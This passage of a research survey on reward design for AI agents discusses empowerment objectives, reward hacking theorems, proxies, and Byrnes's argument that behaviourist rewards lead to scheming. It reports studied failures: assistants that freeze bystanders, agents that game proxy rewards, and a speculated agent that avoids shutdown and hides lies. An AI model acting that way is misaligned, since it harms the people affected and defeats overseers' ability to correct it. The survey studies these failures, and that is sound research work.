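An earlier version of the objective has been tested in one experiment, in a room similar to ours. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal, and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The room contained only one person, so the experiment didn't test how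 the robot would divide power between people.

### When one person's gain is another's loss

Empowering one person can leave another with less control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in 5×5 grids with movable boxes. The bystander counted as disempowered if their three-step empowerment, summed over the episode, was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts.

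| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for the user's empowerment | Rewarded for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. The two rewards differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowering assistant assumes from the start that the bystander moves at random, so it gains less from freezing the bystander.

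Any loss of power counts as disempowerment, so these figures show how often bystanders lost power but not how much. They also depend on the baseline, which here is an assistant that acts at random. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left the box where it was. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but it wouldn't count if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

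One possible remedy is to include the bystander's empowerment in the reward. Yang and colleagues tried this, weighting both people equally, in 106 layouts where the empowering assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The assistant also has to know what each bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd. Heitzig and Potham's formula is a principled way to combine people's power, but it requires even more information about them.

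The designer must also decide who counts, because the formula gives no weight to anyone left out. The total also depends on the number of people. If one person with 2 bits of power is joined by another, P falls from 2 to 1. Adding anyone with limited power lowers the total, so an assistant that could influence how many people there will be would have a reason to prefer fewer. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings, as they do in theories of welfare.

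### Unwanted options and wrong models

A person may not care about most of their options. If the far side of a door contains 12 empty squares and the near side contains one square with a telephone, counting squares makes the door look far more important than the telephone. The count also depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the equal count with probabilities that the assistant updates as it observes the person. This would give the telephone more weight if people usually want it, but the assistant would again have to infer the person's goals and could get them wrong. How quickly it updates determines how much it relies on its guess about those goals.

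Errors in the model of human behaviour are harder to avoid, because power is a prediction about what people would manage to do. If a person's β is 3 but the assistant believes β is 2, the assistant will offer about 6 options instead of 19. Overestimating people's abilities can be worse, since the assistant may conclude that they already have plenty of power and need no help. Choosing actions less decisively limits how far the assistant exploits such errors but doesn't correct them. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the whole approach, including the training of the world model.

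### People who want a result

People often want something done without having to make more choices. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) use *HumanAgencyBench* to test whether language models support human agency, for example by asking clarifying questions when a request leaves out crucial information. They recognise that an experienced user may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. The benchmark gives a higher score to a model that asks first, even though asking serves this user worse.

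One reply is that immediate preferences aren't always a good guide. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, training for short-term user satisfaction may encourage behaviour that undermines people's long-term empowerment. This is a reason to measure both satisfaction and empowerment, but it doesn't show that an assistant should respond with a question when a person asks for an answer.

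A better reply is that an obedient assistant gives people power. If the robot fetches the key whenever someone asks for it, that person can get through the door by speaking, and C rises for every goal on the other side. An assistant that maximises human power therefore has a reason to carry out requests, including requests to finish the whole job. It has this reason only if the measure includes the person's ability to give instructions. Du and colleagues' substitute measured the variety of places the spacecraft could end up, and a copilot that put too much weight on it kept the craft in the air when the player wanted to land.

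## Why optimising the proxy can defeat its purpose

The copilot that hovered over the landing site was doing what its reward favoured. Its designers saw the problem and could lower a weight. The case for leaving the task out of a reward depends on whether doing so makes such failures rarer or more common.

A task-agnostic reward may make errors rarer because the designer has less to get right. A designer who rewards reaching a particular key, door and goal has to write a new reward for every room. If each reward independently has a 5% chance of containing a serious error, the chance that at least one of 20 rooms has a faulty reward is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A designer who rewards new views can test the same reward in all 20 rooms, and fixing a fault found in one room fixes it in the other 19.

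The same sharing also supports the opposite argument, because a fault that none of the 20 rooms exposes carries over to every later room. Metoyer's search missed the reset action in this way. More testing can't fix a second problem. New views and open options help an agent find the goal but stop helping once it has found it, and the reward doesn't distinguish before from after. By contrast, even a badly written key-and-door reward usually still gives the agent credit for reaching the goal.

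### Proxies that no agent can hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe however an agent optimises it. The paper defines a proxy and a task reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the task return. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the task return.

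In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though its task return is 1 rather than 2. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

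But this proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random:

| Policy | Task return | Proxy return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean the attic and the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Clean the attic and the bedroom with probability 0.75, otherwise nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Skalse and colleagues proved that something like this happens with almost every proxy. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

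A mixture of two policies has a return between theirs. Suppose the proxy and the task reward agree on the best and worst policies, but a third policy is 30% of the way from worst to best under the task reward and 60% under the proxy. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.45, and otherwise the worst, is 45% of the way up under both. The task reward therefore ranks this agent above the third policy, while the proxy ranks it below. The proxy can avoid every such reversal only by placing each policy at the same relative height as the task reward does, which makes the two equivalent.

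Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem also holds for agents whose actions depend only on their current state, even though such agents can't toss a coin once and remember the result. It still holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies that explore a little.

The theorem also implies that if two possible tasks rank policies differently, any non-trivial task-agnostic proxy is hackable for at least one of them, because it can't be equivalent to both. Reaching the goal and bringing the key back with the door shut are two such tasks. The theorem assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends on the current state and action, so for a novelty bonus the state has to include what the agent has already seen. Potential-based shaping is safe because adding it to the task reward gives an equivalent reward.

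The result changes when the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues showed that a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the task reward then exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and a proxy that prefers one of the two must rank them either as the task reward does or the other way round. Even where an unhackable proxy exists, a designer would need to know the task reward to recognise it.

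Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the proxy. The requirement is then only that an agent which earns more proxy reward than the reference policy doesn't earn less task reward.

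The theorem also applies to task-specific rewards. A reward for one narrow task omits most of what people value, so it is hackable relative to a reward that includes everything they value. The theorem shows that neither kind of proxy is safe under every possible form of optimisation. It doesn't show how likely an agent is to hack either one or how much harm would result, so it doesn't settle whether leaving out the task makes a proxy safer.

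### When a means becomes an end

People often want something only because it leads to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines the error of rewarding such a means as if it were an end. Even a small error of this kind can do a great deal of harm, because an agent may keep collecting reward for the means indefinitely and never go on to the end.

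Their example is a small decision process with three states, which we can adapt to the room. While the agent searches for the key, it earns 0 per step and has a 1 in 15 chance of finding the key on each step. While it holds the key, it earns −1 per step. If it uses the key, it reaches the goal on the next step and earns 20, then has to search for a new key. An agent that always uses the key immediately spends an average of 15 steps searching, one holding the key and one at the goal. Its average task reward is (20 − 1) / 17 ≈ 1.12 per step.

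Now suppose the designer tries to help by paying the agent for holding the key. The table shows the average reward per step.

| Proxy reward for holding the key | Proxy average if it keeps the key | Proxy average if it goes to the goal | Task average under the better of the two |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 (same as the task reward) | −1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.26 | −1 |

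With a key reward of 1, the agent still goes to the goal. With 1.5, it gets more total reward by holding the key forever, which gives the worst possible task return here, even though the goal reward is still 13 times the key reward. The threshold is 1.25. If the agent had only a 1 in 100 chance of finding the key on each step, the threshold would be about 0.2, or a hundredth of the goal reward.

Marklund and colleagues generalise this by mixing the task reward with the value of each state, which measures how much reward the best policy can expect from there on:

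proxy = (1 − β) × task reward + β × value

They proved that for any fixed β above 0, the best policy under the proxy gets stuck at the means if the goal's reward is large enough and the search is long enough. The theorem covers only this three-state process, but they expect the same problem wherever a highly rewarding state is hard to revisit and a state leading to it is easy to stay in but worth little in itself.

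The problem can also arise when a program learns the reward from people's choices. Someone may choose vegetables for their health, but a program that treats every choice as a sign of immediate enjoyment will conclude that the person likes vegetables. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward and stayed at the top of a ladder on the way to the key. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If its reward favours sessions in which a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, curing the patient would end such sessions.

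Novelty and options are also means, but novelty rewards fade with repetition, while empowerment rewards can last indefinitely. Suppose an agent is next to the goal, with a task reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and an episode that ends at the goal. If it also earns β times its empowerment at each step, and its empowerment there is 4.6 bits, waiting forever is worth 4.6β / (1 − 0.99) = 460β, so the agent does better to wait if β is above about 0.002. A count bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a square, falls to 0.01β per step after 10,000 visits. Waiting there is then worth only about β, so the agent goes to the goal unless β is roughly as large as the task reward. Fading therefore gives novelty rewards some protection that empowerment and coverage rewards lack, provided the agent has no endless source of new experiences.

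### How much information a safe reward needs

The same three researchers then asked how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent for its reward to be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make these assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.
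- The agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy.
- The designer's scores for different outcomes are independent random draws from one distribution, and they are unrelated to which outcomes the agent can achieve.

One definition of catastrophe compares an agent's results with two baselines. An agent with no information about its environment or the designer's wishes is useless but mostly harmless, like a robot that falls over because its network is untrained. An agent that knows its environment and maximises an arbitrary reward can do far more damage, because it may rearrange the world to serve a goal that nobody holds. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between these two baselines.

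To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

bits ≥ (1/p) × KL(v ‖ u)

Here v is the safety threshold. The number u is the average score from maximising the best reward chosen without information about this designer, plus half the standard deviation of that score. The KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that the agent could bring about any one outcome. A small p raises the requirement because the agent needs a long list of acceptable alternatives in case it cannot bring about its first choices.

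With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is not impossible. The argument that safe rewards are impractical therefore depends on more extreme numbers. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives, but these are rough guesses.

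A reward chosen with no information about what this designer wants falls below the threshold by definition when such an agent maximises it. This result isn't decisive against task-agnostic rewards, because it depends heavily on the assumption that scores are independent. That assumption is close to Ollivier's white-noise prior, under which no kind of outcome is more likely to be good than any other. A designer who rewards novelty or people's options is betting that some kinds of outcome are better, and the theorem's assumption rules out that bet. A second version of the theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a score, but the scores of different groups are still independent.

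Limiting the agent's capability changes the conclusion. Suppose the agent chooses a probability distribution over policies to maximise

λ × proxy return − KL(chosen distribution ‖ uninformed distribution)

where the uninformed distribution spreads its choices evenly over the best policies available without information, and λ sets how strongly the agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, even a tiny amount of information about the designer's preferences is enough for some proxy and some positive λ to beat the uninformed policy. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Language models trained on their own majority votes showed a similar pattern, with accuracy rising before it collapsed.

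The law guarantees that a suitable λ exists but gives no method for finding it, and in practice finding it requires some measure of the task. Limiting capability also gives up much of what a more capable agent could achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants as it acts, which would remove the first assumption.

### Staying where the proxy works

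According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a reward that tracks the goal under that behaviour. The paper calls this behaviour the base policy and requires the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the task reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking is then defined as an agent trained on the proxy earning less task reward than the base policy.

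Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained simulated self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the ramps onto a motorway, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation observed among them did not reflect this behaviour.

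Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on how badly such an agent can do:

task gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the rewards it receives. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the agent's distribution of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over the agent's own states and actions, of

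(agent's frequency / base policy's frequency) − 1

Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time beyond the locked door, and r is 0.8. If the agent raises this to 2% and otherwise behaves like the base policy on each side of the door, χ² is about 0.01, and a proxy gain of more than 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a task gain. If the agent raises it to 50%, χ² is about 24, and the guarantee requires a proxy gain of more than 3 standard deviations. If the base policy never goes through the door, the theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that does.

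The guarantee therefore fits novelty rewards poorly, because they are meant to take the agent to states it has rarely or never visited. It fits a confidence reward for a language model better, because the pretrained model is a natural base policy and a designer can check on a sample of answers whether confidence correlates with correctness.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for moving away from the base policy in five environments. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from restrictions, and the glucose proxy gave more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health. The chatbot's proxy was a small model of human preferences, and a larger one was used as the task reward. In the tomato-watering grid, the proxy also rewarded a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants looked watered to it. The table gives median task rewards over five runs; higher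 is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with usual KL penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on task reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
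| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did much worse than the base policy every time. The KL penalty commonly used in training language models compares the agent's action probabilities in each state with the base policy's. In the glucose task, it prevented the disastrous result of training on the proxy alone, but the agent did no better than the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the agent's actions but can eventually take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty compares the states the agent reaches as well as its actions, so it accounts for that change in glucose. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, comparing states as well as actions makes no difference, so the two penalties differ only in using χ² or KL.

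These improvements are large, but they are for each penalty at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the task reward. A designer without a task reward would have to estimate that strength from the correlation. In the pandemic simulation, even the best penalised agent did far worse than one trained on the task reward. All five proxies were also attempts to describe a particular task, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a task-agnostic reward.

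### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another approach is to have the agent doubt its reward in unfamiliar situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward that a designer writes as evidence about the reward they want. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environments where they developed it. The agent then applies Bayes' rule:

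P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, development environments) × P(true reward)

Suppose a designer settled on a reward for new views after trying it in 20 rooms, none of which contained a vase. In a later room, the agent can earn a new view worth 1 by knocking over a vase. The designer may not care about vases, or may value each broken vase at −10, which would make knocking one over worth 1 − 10 = −9. Both hypotheses explain the written reward equally well, because vases made no difference in the 20 rooms, so the agent's initial probabilities for them don't change. If it started with 50% for each, breaking the vase has an expected value of −4, so the agent leaves it alone, whereas an agent that took the written reward literally would break it.

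The result depends on the initial probabilities. If the agent thinks there is only a 5% chance that vases matter, the expected value is +0.5 and the agent breaks the vase. *Inverse Reward Design* therefore proposes that the agent also avoid states whose reward is very uncertain. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method reduced reward hacking in experiments, and an agent can ask its user about the states it is most uncertain about.

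A designer who tests one reward in twenty rooms without vases learns no more about how it handles vases than from testing it in one of them, while testing it in a single room with a vase could be enough to find out. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) instead has the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these rewards as independent evidence about a single true reward.

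A novelty reward is hard to interpret this way because a designer might choose it for almost any task that involves searching, so it provides little evidence about which task they have in mind. The agent would remain uncertain about many unfamiliar states and avoid them, even though the written reward favours visiting them. To explore at all, it would need a limit on how much harm an unfamiliar state could do, or a person it could ask.

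### Can any such reward produce good motives?

The failures so far come from the behaviour a reward encourages. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement-learning agents, makes the broader claim that nobody knows of a reward function that would give a highly capable agent good motives. He is responding to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, to reward agents using measurements from the world, such as exam results, heart rate or profit. A neural network would combine these signals to suit each user's goal, and the user's feedback would correct the combination over time. Silver and Sutton also mention an argument that one simple signal might be enough to produce broad ability, because achieving even a simple goal in a complex world can take many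 skills.

Byrnes replies that an agent with such broad ability would also find unwanted ways to earn each signal. If it earns reward for a user's daily steps, it could attach the step counter to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. If it earns reward for positive feedback, it could pressure the user into giving it. Choosing flexibly among a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

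Today, developers who see an agent misbehave turn it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work for a while and then fail, because an agent that plans well enough will plan to avoid being turned off, and could do so by behaving well until developers can no longer stop it.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes traces the problem to rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. With such a reward, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, so the agent learns to avoid getting caught. Curiosity rewards are an exception because they depend on the agent's internal state, but that doesn't make them safe. An agent rewarded for surprise has no more reason to care about people than one rewarded for profit.

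Byrnes thinks a good reward function probably exists, and cites human social instincts as evidence. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that people feel bad when they think about someone suffering, even if nobody will find out what they did. On his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings in their presence and retains this ability when they are absent. Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward in code.

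One objection is that language models learn much of their behaviour by imitating human text. Byrnes accepts that a current model's kindness is some evidence of good tendencies, but his argument is about agents whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning. It applies more to language models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning.

A commenter on *Reward Function Design* proposes making agents averse to risk. If an agent values resources w at 1 − e^(−w), no amount of resources is worth more than 1. A guaranteed payment of 2 is worth 0.86, so the agent would prefer it to an 80% chance of seizing unlimited resources and a 20% chance of getting nothing. If the chance of success were 99%, the payment would have to be at least 4.6. A modest payment could therefore be enough to get the agent to cooperate, provided that it has these preferences and trusts people to pay.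 But Byrnes's reply to a related suggestion, about goals that would let people shut an agent down, also applies here, because describing a motive isn't the same as writing a reward that reliably produces it.

Another commenter suggests that an agent could treat its reward as evidence about what is valuable, much as in inverse reward design. The agent would then have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later discover that it was wrong. This helps only if training produces an agent that treats its reward this way, and Byrnes points out that different learning algorithms can produce agents that treat their rewards differently.

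Someone else asks whether researchers could search for good rewards in simulations with many agents. Byrnes agrees that some settings may have to come from experiments, since even human drives cause serious trouble when they are too strong or too weak. But he thinks theory first has to supply a set of candidate rewards that includes some good ones. Simulated tests could also mislead, for example by selecting an agent that is compassionate towards other AI systems but indifferent to people.

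Byrnes shows informally how an agent could exploit each reward he considers, but he does not prove that every reward of this kind fails. His case is strongest for agents that can defeat attempts to correct them, because developers of weaker agents can still notice a bad reward and replace it.
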